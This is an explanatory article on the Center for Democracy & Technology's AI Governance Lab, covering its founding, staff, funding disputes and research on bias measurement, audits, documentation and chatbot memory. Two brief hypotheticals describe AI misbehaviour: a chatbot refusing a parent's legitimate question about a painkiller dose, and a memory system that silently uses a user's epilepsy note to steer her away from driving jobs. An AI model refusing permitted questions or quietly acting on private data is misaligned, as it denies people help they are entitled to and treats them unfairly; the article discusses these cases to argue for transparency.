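# The AI Governance Lab of the Center for Democracy & Technology

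## How the lab was founded, who runs it and who funds it

The AI Governance Lab is part of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology. The lab publishes research on how companies should test and document artificial intelligence, and it advises governments on how to regulate it. CDT launched the lab in October 2023 under Miranda Bogen, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta.

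CDT is much older than the lab. Jerry Berman, a former lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union who later directed the Electronic Frontier Foundation, started it in 1994, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT)*, a critical profile on a website of the conservative Capital Research Center. In 1996 Berman organized a coalition against the anti-indecency provisions of the Communications Decency Act, and the Supreme Court struck them down the following year. CDT is based in Washington and, according to Stand Together Trust's *Center for Democracy and Technology*, has a Europe office in Brussels. Its staff work in separate teams on subjects such as privacy, free expression, surveillance and elections. The lab is one of these teams, so a position CDT takes is not necessarily the lab's.

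"AI governance" covers the laws, technical standards and company practices that guide how people build and use AI systems and determine who is responsible when those systems cause harm. Much of the debate is about the roles of developers, the organizations that build AI systems, and deployers, the organizations that put them to use. If a firm trains a language model and a bank uses it to sort loan applications, the firm is the developer and the bank is a deployer. The developer knows what went into the model and the bank knows the applicants, so a rule that addresses only one of them can miss much of the risk. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count as frontier changes as the technology advances.

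### The launch and the gap it was meant to fill

CDT announced the lab on Monday, October 23, 2023, when the White House was about to issue an executive order on AI and the British government was about to host an international summit on AI safety. In a newsletter that Friday, *AI Regulation Heats Up*, CDT said the lab would deal directly with AI companies and with bodies that bring companies and outsiders together, support public interest advocates, and guide policymakers on standards and best practices.

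Three weeks later, Bogen explained the reasoning at a public event, which Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023) records. She said that governments had begun to act, and that the next phase would be about working out what it takes to hold a system and its makers accountable and which evaluations still need to be developed. Those discussions centered on the companies that build the technology, and the lab was meant to bring in more people who represent the public interest.

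### The people

Bogen was an outside critic of technology companies before she worked inside one and then left. At Upturn, a nonprofit research group in Washington, she co-authored research showing that Facebook's ad delivery could lead to biased outcomes. During delivery, the platform's software picks which members of an advertiser's chosen audience see the ad, so a skew can arise even if the advertiser made a neutral choice. She also studied the use of AI in hiring and co-chaired a working group on fairness, transparency and accountability at the Partnership on AI, a forum of companies and nonprofits.

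At Meta, Bogen was policy lead on fairness and equity and then policy manager on AI. Her work there included large efforts to measure and reduce bias in products, company-wide governance practices, and methods for measuring racial disparities without exposing people's private data, according to ITIF's biography, *Miranda Bogen*. By November 2026 she was both director of the lab and chief technologist, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

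Kevin Bankston, the senior advisor, also came from Meta, where he was AI policy director. He had previously directed the Open Technology Institute, worked at CDT as senior counsel and free expression director, and spent almost a decade at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, leading its advocacy on internet and cellphone surveillance. The 2024 tax filing in ProPublica's *Center For Democracy And Technology* lists his pay as $165,267, close to Bogen's $171,064.

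The advisory committee consists of Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes tests of AI systems; Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models; Deb Raji, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation; and Dave Willner, a fellow at Stanford. CDT says that they serve in a personal capacity and advise on the lab's priorities and substantive work.

It is less clear who else works there. In June 2024 CDT's team page listed Bogen, Bankston, the research fellow Gabriel Nicholas and the senior technologist Hannah Quay-de la Vallee as the leadership team. Nicholas had been at CDT before the lab existed and had studied the weaknesses of multilingual language models trained mostly on English. In November 2025 the page still showed the same four names, and the same advisers with the same affiliations. It may have been out of date by then, and it does not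 establish who had left by late 2026. It also omits Amy Winecoff, Ruchika Joshi, Chinmay Deshpande and Matt O'Shaughnessy, researchers who have worked at the lab.

### The theory of change

Soon after the launch, Bogen and Bankston described their goals for the lab in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. They argued that nearly everyone can accept in theory that AI should be fair and safe. Bogen said that whether an intervention really holds developers to account depends on what these words come to mean in implementation.

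Working out the details requires knowing how companies build their systems, and people tend to assume that only the companies know this. The lab's founders had learned some of it at Meta and proposed to share it with advocates, to balance the industry's own account. They also wanted to influence companies from within. Bankston said he had learned at Meta how best to support a company's internal ethics advocates, whose job is to change their leaders' minds. If that works, the company adopts a practice and shows that it is feasible, which makes it easier for a regulator to require the same of every company.

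At Brookings, Bogen gave some examples of what such a practice might be. One was breaking down main performance figures by group, which she said few developers do at all. A system that is right about 95% of the time overall may be right 99% of the time for four fifths of its users but only 80% of the time for the rest. Another example was keeping records of which data went into a system and which models run in which products. A company without such records may learn of a flaw and a remedy but not know where to apply the remedy.

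The lab has pursued this partly by joining bodies that write standards. A mailing from CDT (2024) listed its part in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the AI safety consortium of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and in industry groups such as MLCommons. CDT later described the lab's output as practical advice on how developers can protect users' rights "while supporting innovation".

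The weakness in this reasoning is that companies can ignore good advice. Bogen seems to have recognized this from the start. At Brookings, she remarked that very few companies or institutions give up flexibility or power unless circumstances are dire. Her view in 2026 was, if anything, firmer. Broadband Breakfast quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and she pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. On that view, technical advice changes little without outside pressure, from law or elsewhere.

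### Catastrophic risk and present harm

The lab began its work just as governments were starting to focus on the most capable AI models. Michelle Donelan, the British minister responsible for the November 2023 summit, told the Brookings audience that the event had focused only on these frontier models because other international efforts had not. CDT attended and joined other civil society groups there in a statement that called this focus too narrow. Bogen said afterwards that the groups were pleasantly surprised that the discussions acknowledged current problems and that the summit's set date had pushed governments to publish commitments.

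She objected to using capability as the test of what deserves attention, though she did not dispute that frontier models may carry special risks. She argued that very simple models can already wreak havoc in people's lives, and that models somewhat below the frontier can pose some of the same dangers as those at the top. She also thought that the summit had treated risk too much as a property of the model. She cited research at Duke University on software that detects sepsis in hospital patients, where much depended on whether the staff who read its output understood and trusted it, which no test of the model alone would have revealed.

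She proposed building "common infrastructure" that serves both concerns. Records and evaluations help to find discrimination now and would be needed for catastrophic risks later. A company that uses them on ordinary products also gives outsiders some reason to believe its promises about riskier ones. Bankston similarly told IAPP that regulators must "walk and chew gum at the same time". The approach is sensible, but it works best for shared tools, such as documentation, and less well where time and money are short. A test for whether a model could help someone make a weapon is little use for judging whether it treats job applicants fairly, so somebody has to decide which test to pay for first.

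Bogen predicted that day that companies would build the models behind chatbots into agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, and warned that this would bring back the old worries about automated decisions. Her forecast has held up well, and by 2026 the lab regularly worked on agents.

The emphasis had changed little by then, but the politics had shifted. OpenAI was supporting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House that would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and Anthropic and Microsoft had proposed similar ideas. The lab takes part in the debate about catastrophic risk, mostly by arguing that it leaves too much out. In a September 2026 paper, Bogen and her co-authors observed that industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The organizers of a Washington conference on December 1 put her on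 a panel about catastrophic risk with a representative of OpenAI.

### The money

The lab does not publish separate accounts, so its finances have to be inferred from CDT's. CDT's *Financials* gives the following breakdown for 2024, based on unaudited figures for the United States.

| Source of income, 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | $5,832,748 | 55% |
| Corporations | $2,547,215 | 24% |
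| Events | $1,071,597 | 10% |
| Court settlement awards and other income, including donated legal work | $780,828 | 7% |
| Individuals | $303,533 | 3% |
| Total | $10,535,921 | |

Revenue in the tax filing for the same year is somewhat higher, at $11,272,645, up from $7,827,023 in 2023. Revenue in 2022 was almost the same as in 2024, so the increase is not evidence that the lab brought in a lot of new money.

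The corporate share is probably larger than 24%, because companies also buy sponsorships for Tech Prom, CDT's annual benefit. If all event income came from companies, which is surely an overestimate, the share would be 34%.

Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000 in 2024. So did the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Uber each gave at least $100,000, OpenAI at least $50,000, and Anthropic and Cohere, another developer of language models, at least $10,000 each. Google and Meta together supplied at least 9% of the year's income, but their exact share can't be calculated because these amounts are minimums.

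When the lab opened, Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks* named the Ford Foundation, Open Society Foundations and Siegel Family Endowment among its funders, without giving amounts, and named no technology company. The MacArthur Foundation gave CDT $50,000 in 2025 for educational material on AI for policymakers, and has also supported CDT's general operations as it continues its work on AI, but this funding isn't tied to the lab. General support can pay for almost anything, including the lab. Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* lists two grants of this type, $750,000 in 2023 and $1.2 million in 2025, and corporate gifts may well help fund the lab in the same way.

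### The dispute over independence

Critics have questioned CDT's industry funding since long before the lab existed. Around January 2015, CDT held one of three chairs in a group drafting a "Do Not Track" standard, which would let people tell websites not to track them. In the Washington Examiner's *Rigged?*, Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said he was troubled that groups claiming to speak for internet users on privacy took money from the companies that create the risks. CDT spokesman Brian Wesolowski replied that donors did not influence CDT's positions.

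The following year, the Washington Free Beacon's *Consumer Watchdog Took Millions From Google, Quiet on Privacy Concerns* reported that Google had given CDT $2.5 million between 2010 and 2014, and that CDT was pressing for privacy rules on broadband companies while staying out of a dispute over Google's plans for television boxes. Anne Weismann of the Campaign for Accountability, a corporate ethics group, said that such generosity "tempers potential criticism". CDT answered that its agenda was not tied to contributions and that its work at the regulator focused on the broadband proceeding. Both explanations fit the facts, since a small organization has to stay out of most disputes.

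According to figures CDT volunteered for *Facebook, Google Donate Heavily to Privacy Advocacy Groups* (Stoller, 2019), it received $430,000 from Google and $330,000 from Facebook in 2018, nearly a sixth of that year's revenue. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, which takes no money from either company, argued that donations let companies influence a nonprofit's decisions "even subtly". Daniel Stevens, then head of the Campaign for Accountability, which declined to name its own donors, said that lawmakers often have no idea who is behind an advocacy group. Michelle Richardson, who ran CDT's privacy work, replied that the companies' money went into a general fund and had no effect on CDT's model privacy legislation.

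According to InfluenceWatch, Jimmy Quinn of *National Review* criticized NBC News in March 2024 for quoting CDT against a TikTok ban without mentioning that TikTok had given CDT more than $100,000.

CDT's safeguards are a written policy on which gifts it accepts, yearly outside audits, a public list of donors by size, and a statement that supporters have no influence over its projects or the content of its research. Five entries on the 2024 donor list are anonymous, including one for at least $50,000. CDT has also had a tie to industry through its board. InfluenceWatch's profile lists Julie Brill, the board's treasurer until October 2024, as a deputy general counsel of Microsoft.

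No critic named here connects a donation to a particular position of the lab. The complaints of 2015, 2016 and 2019 predate it, and the one about TikTok involved CDT's Free Expression Project. The limited evidence from the lab's own work suggests that it doesn't simply adopt its donors' positions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all gave to CDT in 2024, and all have supported some form of outside assessment, yet the paper Bogen co-wrote in September 2026 warned that such schemes could end up serving the companies under review, or protect large companies from smaller rivals.

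Chester's subtler version is harder to test. Jake Goldenfein and Monique Mann argue in a 2022 article that civil society groups exert influence by shaping which parts of the technology business come up for regulation at all (abstract reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Cooption*, 2022). Such an effect would show in the subjects the lab never takes up. Its founders chose from the outset to work closely with companies, and that choice would probably look much the same whether or not the companies funded the lab.

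## Measuring, testing and auditing AI systems

Much of the lab's research is about whether tests of AI systems work, which somebody has to know before a regulator can sensibly require them. In March 2024 Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen published *Trustworthy AI Needs Trustworthy Measurements*, a response to the launch of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body whose standards companies seemed likely to adopt. It concerns measurement validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Winecoff had trained in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers have long argued about validity, and had then built recommendation software for online retailers.

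### How a precise test can miss its target

Nobody can observe fairness or sadness directly. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow at Center for Democracy & Technology*, Winecoff said that emotion researchers choose something they can measure, such as how sad a picture makes someone feel on a scale of one to five, and qualify their conclusions because the rating is incomplete. Her example of a poor choice was judging teachers by how much their students like them, since students tend to like undemanding teachers and may love one who shows movies all the time. Such a survey could give the same score every term and still be a poor measure of teaching quality.

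Some tests of AI systems have the same flaw. A fairness benchmark is a dataset for checking whether a model's outputs are biased, often by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to different words. If a model assigns a higher probability to "mother" than to "father" in a sentence about someone cooking dinner for the children, it may have learned a stereotype. But Winecoff pointed to work by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, who found a benchmark item about a civil servant who was either a bureaucrat or a beekeeper at heart. No stereotype contrasts bureaucrats with beekeepers, so the model's result on this item counts toward the score even though it is irrelevant to fairness.

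Reading a benchmark's items catches errors like this one, and Winecoff recommended it as a first "sniff test", but it can't establish that the benchmark predicts what happens to people. With software that screens resumes, it is easier to find out whether the software is equally accurate for men and women than whether the companies using it are equally likely to hire them. Accuracy is only a proxy for the hiring outcome, which also depends on the interface and on any other software connected to the model. Developers also have to define equality, because equal access to a product is different from equally good results for its users. Winecoff noted that a concrete definition can be uncomfortable because it reveals what a company is not prioritizing.

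Validity is still a problem well beyond fairness tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found persistent weaknesses. Its first recommendations are to define the phenomenon and then measure only that phenomenon. Psychologists would have given roughly the same advice decades ago, and the lab's contribution here was mostly to bring it to AI engineers, who had seldom learned it.

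### Finding bias without knowing who people are

A valid measure of bias usually needs information that companies don't have. A lender can't compare its approval rates for Black and white applicants unless it knows, or can estimate, who belongs to which group. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, pointed out that most fairness methods need demographic data and that collecting it carries social risks. Legal limits and privacy concerns often stop practitioners from getting the data. If they do get it, they may expand surveillance or put people in the wrong group. CDT's *PAI Partner Roundtable*, an event page, notes that marginalized people are particularly exposed to these harms.

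The lab's first major report, the 120-page *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, appeared in May 2024. CDT (2024) described it as help for companies, agencies and researchers, particularly where demographic data is not available. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Bogen and her colleagues reviewed five approaches:

- Ask people directly, which raises questions of privacy, choice and the quality of the answers.
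- Observe or infer the trait, for example by estimating someone's sex from a first name.
- Use a proxy, such as a neighborhood or a preferred language.
- Combine the company's data with another dataset that has the missing information.
- Look for cohorts, clusters of people for whom the system performs differently, without starting from demographic labels.

The cheaper methods can produce misleading results. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B. The groups are the same size, and a proxy assigns a random 20% of each to the other group. Of the people labeled A, 80% belong to A and 20% to B, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. The rate for people labeled B is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%. The lender therefore measures a gap of 12 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

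More generally, if the groups are equal in size and a proxy mislabels a share *e* of each at random, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2*e*). At an error rate of 50%, the labels carry no information about group and the measured gap disappears. A lender that knows the error rate can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by (1 − 2*e*), in this case 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. But to learn the error rate, the lender normally needs to know the true group of at least some applicants, so the proxy reduces but does not remove the need for sensitive data.

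Real errors rarely follow such a simple pattern. If a lender uses neighborhood as the proxy, for example, it may mislabel mainly those members of group B who live in rich areas and usually get loans. Counting them in group A lowers the approval rate of the people still labeled B, so the lender may overestimate the gap. A company that reports a disparity based on inferred data should therefore also report what it knows about the errors.

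Some of the report's safeguards are familiar security measures. A company can replace names with codes, encrypt the records, limit which staff may use them and for what purpose, or store them with an outside intermediary. It can also keep very little data by using what the report called ephemeral methods, in which software estimates people's groups on the fly and immediately merges the estimates into summary statistics. Other techniques protect the calculation. Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of random noise to results so that nobody can learn much about one person from them. Secure multiparty computation lets several organizations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The report also recommended privacy impact assessments and oversight by committees or boards.

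Some of these protections make the measurement worse. Noise distorts results most for small groups, which are often the ones a bias test is meant to protect. If people can opt out, those who remain may not be typical, and the authors cautioned that relying on consent can conflict with reducing bias. They noted that the European Union's AI Act allows organizations to process sensitive data without relying on consent alone where strictly necessary to find and correct bias in high-risk systems. On the whole, the safeguards protect better against leaks and misuse than against misclassification. Encryption, for example, does not help someone whom a proxy has put in the wrong group.

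### What an assessment is for

By 2025 governments were writing audits and impact assessments into law without agreeing on what those terms meant. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) proposed starting from an assessment's purpose, which can be to inform people about a system's characteristics and risks, evaluate whether its safeguards are adequate, communicate the findings to others, or change how a company behaves.

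The purpose of a test determines its method, even when tests share a name. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system produce harmful outputs or reveal weaknesses. A developer looking for harms that nobody has thought of needs a broad mix of testers who are free to use the system as they like, but one checking whether a particular safeguard holds may do better with a few specialists and a strict protocol. A single exercise will probably achieve only one of these aims, even if the company claims both.

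Bogen then sorted assessments by scope and by independence. Scope has four levels, ranging from a search for any harm to the calculation of a single figure. The last column of this table applies these levels to a hypothetical hiring tool.

| Scope | What the assessor does | Typical example | Applied to a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Looks for harms beyond any existing list | Interviews with affected communities | Ask rejected applicants and recruiters what goes wrong |
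| Structured | Works through a defined set of harms | Human rights impact assessment | Check for bias, privacy problems and barriers for disabled applicants |
| Focused | Studies one harm in depth, or checks a procedure | Bias audit | Find out whether and why the tool disadvantages women |
| Specific | Applies a defined metric or requirement | Adverse impact ratio | Divide women's selection rate by men's |

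Broad inquiries, such as the sepsis study Bogen had cited at Brookings, can produce unexpected findings. But critics can dismiss them as unrigorous, and a company that conducts its own can avoid topics that would embarrass it. Specific tests are harder to dispute, and a poor result can prompt a fix or keep a product off the market. These tests, however, can find only what their designers were looking for. Bogen warned practitioners against moving to specific metrics too early.

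Independence comes in three degrees. A company that assesses itself has low independence but the best access to its own systems. A reasonably disinterested outsider who verifies a system or practice has medium independence. An assessor has high independence if the company can't restrict which questions they ask or how they describe the answers. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses a related distinction based on contracts. In first-party assessment, a company examines itself; in second-party assessment, it has a contract with the assessor; in third-party assessment, it has no contract with the assessor. Policy debates often call both kinds of outsider "third-party", which makes many arrangements sound more independent than they are.

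### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. Bogen lists bias audits in general as focused, but this one belongs at the specific end because its core is an impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most selected group. Its independence is medium at best, since the employer can hire the auditor. Its purpose is to communicate and, presumably, to change what employers do.

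With the approval rates from the lending example, the ratio would be 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. American employment regulators have long used 80% as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination, so that result would be a warning. If a proxy mislabeled a quarter of each group, the measured rates would be 45% and 55%, and the ratio would rise to 82%, above the 80% threshold, even though the tool was no fairer.

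The law has larger gaps. It covers a tool only if the employer gives the tool's output enough weight in the decision, which outsiders can hardly check. The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and the law sets no ratio at which an employer must stop using the tool. In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva concluded that the law appears "scoped too narrowly to meaningfully change employer behavior". Their caution is warranted because even compliance is difficult to measure. If an employer publishes no audit, the public can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has decided that its software isn't covered.

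A narrow test misses some problems, so it is worth using mainly when a bad result has consequences. New York's law requires a narrow test but attaches no consequences to a bad result, so it can create work for auditors without doing much for job applicants. It did help to create that work, and Groves and colleagues name it among the regulations that have encouraged AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are.

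*Assessing AI* offers some advice that would help with any such law. Bogen recommended that evaluators decide before a test which results would cause concern. Otherwise a company can see the result first and then decide it was acceptable. Bogen also recommended that evaluators disclose their methods, assumptions and the version of the system they examined.

### Making auditing a profession

Even a well-designed audit depends on who carries it out. In the interview with Siegel Family Endowment, Winecoff feared a "race to the bottom". Clients want audits that are good, cheap and fast, which is rarely possible, and without agreed standards they have trouble recognizing a good one. A thorough auditor may then lose business to a quick one. As a warning, she cited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its financial auditors had failed to restrain it. She thought many small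 steps encouraged by the organization contributed more to the collapse than any master plan.

One way to improve AI auditing is to make it a profession, with training, certificates and codes of conduct. For *Going pro?* (July 2025), the lab and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, interviewed 15 people with experience in assurance, model evaluation, technical standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should check claims about performance and risk, and examine organizations as well as their systems. They also agreed that practitioners need technical and legal knowledge, and experience in risk management.

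They disagreed about how much of each a practitioner needs and how to apply it. Some wanted technical standards to make the work consistent. Others found that standards in practice narrow both the process and its results, and New York's experience supports this complaint. They also disagreed about who should accredit auditors, and some doubted that certificates would improve the work enough.

Groves and colleagues made seven recommendations, several of which respond to these disputes. They recommended that certification come in modular tracks, because auditing a bank's software takes different knowledge from auditing a social network. Standards bodies should write both general standards and standards for particular systems and sectors. Governments should support training and encourage the organizations that buy AI to rely on assurance. The industry should also develop its own ethical culture,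 since formal rules won't cover every case.

The most debatable recommendation is that standards and training should show clients how assurance serves their business as well as accountability. Governments were turning toward deregulation at the time, so there was reason to look for other incentives. But Winecoff had said the previous year that ethical practice is only sometimes good business, and auditors who sell reassurance have a motive to give it even when it isn't warranted.

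Fifteen interviews are enough to show what practitioners argue about, but not how common each view is or whether certified auditors find more problems than uncertified ones. The researchers also chose people who work in or around assurance, many of whom presumably stand to gain if it grows. Companies that buy audits and people harmed by AI systems might have described the field's needs differently.

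### Outside assessors for frontier models

In 2026 the debate moved to the largest AI developers. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. On September 15 the lab published two papers on the proposals then in circulation. In the one that cites New York's law, the lab's authors distinguished several designs:

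- independent audits of particular uses of AI;
- a market of assessors, often called independent verification organizations, that certify models against specific claims or requirements;
- a single independent or semi-independent body that does the testing;
- a government body that assesses and approves systems before release;
- outside assessors placed within AI companies.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, follows the last design.

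Supporters of frontier auditing, meaning outside scrutiny of frontier models and their makers, have a serious case. Governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to police these models alone. Regular audits could improve safety and security for users, and would let auditors revise their standards based on what goes wrong. Investors and customers in high-stakes industries could also use a model with more confidence.

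CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) partly agrees, saying that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. But it calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge. Evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure, as Winecoff argued in 2024, and experts agree little on which risks matter most. Even an independent auditor can't measure a danger if nobody knows how to measure it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title. An evaluator inside a company still needs a good test, and good documentation to interpret its results.

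The paper's other concerns are political, namely capture by the companies under review and "regulatory moats" against smaller rivals. Auditing is open to capture because many assessors are small and, as Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* notes, at risk of depending financially on the companies they evaluate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors.

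Separate funding would help, but evaluators can depend on companies in other ways. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. It argues that the rules' check on employment misses recent jobs at the company under review, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the rules can't prevent evaluators from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. The post is a polemic, but its last objection is hard to answer as long as companies choose which evaluators to admit. A law could address it by letting a public body appoint the evaluators.

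The warning about civil rights is that an auditor who looks only for catastrophic risks could certify a model as safe without checking whether it treats job applicants or tenants fairly. Defenders of frontier auditing can reply that a regime with one clear task is more likely to do it well, and that discrimination often depends on how a deployer uses a model. Those are fair reasons to audit hiring or lending systems separately, but not to treat a certificate about catastrophic risk as proof of general safety. Audits devoted to civil rights can also be too narrow, as New York's law shows.

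Bogen's broader objection, that testers need other tools alongside them, applies to every design on the list. Broadband Breakfast reports that she wants to know what happens when evaluators find a problem. Her 2025 framework already included some possible answers: penalties, public scrutiny, withdrawal of a system that exceeds a set threshold, and evidence that injured people can use in court. Supporters of frontier auditing expect some of the pressure to come from customers and investors instead. This may work for risks that customers bear themselves, such as a security flaw in a model a bank has bought. It is less likely to help an applicant whom the bank wrongly turns down, because the applicant didn't choose the model and will probably never see the audit.

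## What AI companies should document, disclose and design differently

Auditors can't tell from testing a model why a team chose its training data or which risks it considered, so they depend on the company having recorded this. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) asked how such records are supposed to help and whether they do.

The best-known records are the data sheet and the model card. A data sheet describes what a dataset contains, how people collected and cleaned it, and what its limitations are. A model card describes how a developer built a model, what it is for and how it performed in tests. For a model that predicts how hospital patients' health will change over a year, the data sheet should explain how staff recorded dates, since the predictions depend on them. The model card might warn against using the model for children if the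 developer trained it only on data from adults.

### What the evidence on documentation supports

Winecoff and Bogen started with the references behind the Partnership on AI's guidance and a review of documentation methods relevant to European regulation. They followed citations, consulted experts, searched the archives of two computing conferences, and stopped when new papers raised no new themes. They found 51 publications, of which 37 proposed a way of documenting AI and 22 contained evidence from practice (some did both). Winecoff co-wrote one of the studies. Most of the proposals had been tested only by having somebody fill in the form as a demonstration.

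The simplest reason to document a model is to inform the people who use it later. Many documents are too poor to do this. Fewer than 30% of public model cards include any evaluation results, and some public documentation gives the wrong license. In one study, many non-technical readers couldn't identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation.

Documents might also help teams discuss risks with one another. Staff often skim them and then ask the developers for a meeting. That is a reasonable way to use a document inside one company, but a bank that gets its model from another firm may have nobody to ask.

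A third hope is that writing or reading documentation makes people think about ethics. In one study, practitioners who had data documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often recognized similar concerns when a researcher asked, and both groups struggled to plan how to address them. Even people with a plan may lack the power to carry it out. An ethnographic study of data labeling found practitioners who knew that racial identity was complex but whose organization still sorted people into mutually exclusive categories.

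Finally, documentation might improve development and governance as a whole. Developers who have to justify a choice may choose more carefully, and auditors get evidence of how a company works. This is plausible, but Winecoff and Bogen acknowledged that little evidence directly links documentation to better governance, and most of the studies looked at a single point in time. The research does establish that bad documentation is common, because staff get little credit for writing it and often aren't the people who benefit from it.

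The authors identified five choices that companies face:

- a standard form, which makes models easy to compare, or one adapted to each kind of system;
- one document for everybody, or separate ones for engineers, lawyers and the public;
- a fixed text, or an interactive one that lets readers try the model;
- a short record that people will read, or a full one that covers unusual uses;
- automatic or manual completion.

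Detailed documentation takes time. Practitioners who tried one extensive data form needed two to three hours to complete it, plus time to gather the information. A company with 1,000 datasets would need at least 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work.

Automation would reduce the burden of documentation, but software can only fill in facts such as a dataset's size or a model's type, not why a team chose one dataset over another. People have to write those reasons by hand and keep them current, so the information that matters most for judging risk is also the most likely to go out of date. The sensible compromise is probably to automate the facts and save people's time for explaining the reasons.

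Companies have long published model cards, which researchers proposed in 2019, so the lab can't take credit for the practice. Disclosure also hasn't clearly improved since the lab's study. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The fall may partly reflect a harder test, since the researchers had added new indicators and new companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* reviewed 80 training-data summaries published under the EU's AI Act and found many of them vague or incomplete, which suggests that even a legal duty doesn't guarantee a useful document.

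### Opening up safety training

In safety training, a developer teaches a model what to refuse and how to behave. Typically, people or other models write and rate sample answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In August 2025, CDT said it had pressed for more visibility into this stage so that researchers and other experts could understand how new models are meant to keep people safe. It pointed to model specifications, training datasets and evaluation processes.

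Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a child, and the chatbot refuses to answer. The specification, which sets out the intended behavior, would show whether the company wanted a refusal. The training data would show how its examples handled similar questions, and the evaluations would show how often the finished model follows the rule. A researcher with all three can tell whether the rule was too strict, the examples contradicted it, or the training failed, while a researcher with only the specification knows just what the company intended. A clinic deciding whether to build a service on the model would also need all three.

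Companies could object to publishing their training examples because good ones are expensive and a rival could copy them. Attackers might also use them to look for dangerous requests that the examples don't cover. Both objections are much weaker for the specification, which is mainly a statement of policy. A company could publish a sample of the examples and show the rest to researchers under a confidentiality agreement. That would address most of the concern about trade secrets, but it would again raise the question of who picks the researchers. The case for secrecy is strong for subjects such as weapons, where the examples themselves may be dangerous.

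Some companies have disclosed what is easiest to disclose, but their training data remains mostly hidden. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic with publishing its model specifications and system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany each user's request. The lab did not start this practice, though it may have strengthened the case for it. Anthropic published a list of principles for its Claude models in May 2023, before the lab opened, and OpenAI released its first Model Spec in May 2024.

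### What a chatbot remembers

The lab's work on personalization concerns information about users. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, May 2025) describes how AI products adapt to individual people. According to a post that Bogen shared, Princess Sampson wrote the brief as a Google Public Policy Fellow at CDT. The brief discusses Google's Gemini, among other products.

Most systems that seem to remember a user don't change the underlying model. Loomba and Leong (2026) write in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that such a system "is simply designed to read selected notes". For example, a user might tell a chatbot that she has epilepsy and ask whether she can drink alcohol with her medicine. During the conversation, software sends her earlier messages to the model along with each new one. Afterward, it saves the note "has epilepsy".

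In June, Dana asks for help applying for a job as a delivery driver. The software has converted her notes into strings of numbers that represent their meaning, and it looks for the notes closest in meaning to her request. The note about epilepsy shares no words with the request, but epilepsy is relevant to driving, so the software may add the note to her request without telling her. The model might then mention her condition in the cover letter, or suggest office jobs instead.

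Dana can catch the first mistake by reading the letter, but she may never notice the second because she doesn't see the answer she would have received without the note. In a similar example from Sampson and Bogen, a system adapts its explanations to a user's limited English and also recommends fewer professions.

The note is only one of the places where her condition can end up.

| Where the information is | How it affects an answer | What Dana can do |
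|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Software resends her earlier messages | Start a new conversation, though the company may keep the old one |
| A saved memory | Software adds the note to her request | View or delete it, in products that allow this |
| Connected files or records | Software looks up relevant passages | Remove the files or disconnect the account |
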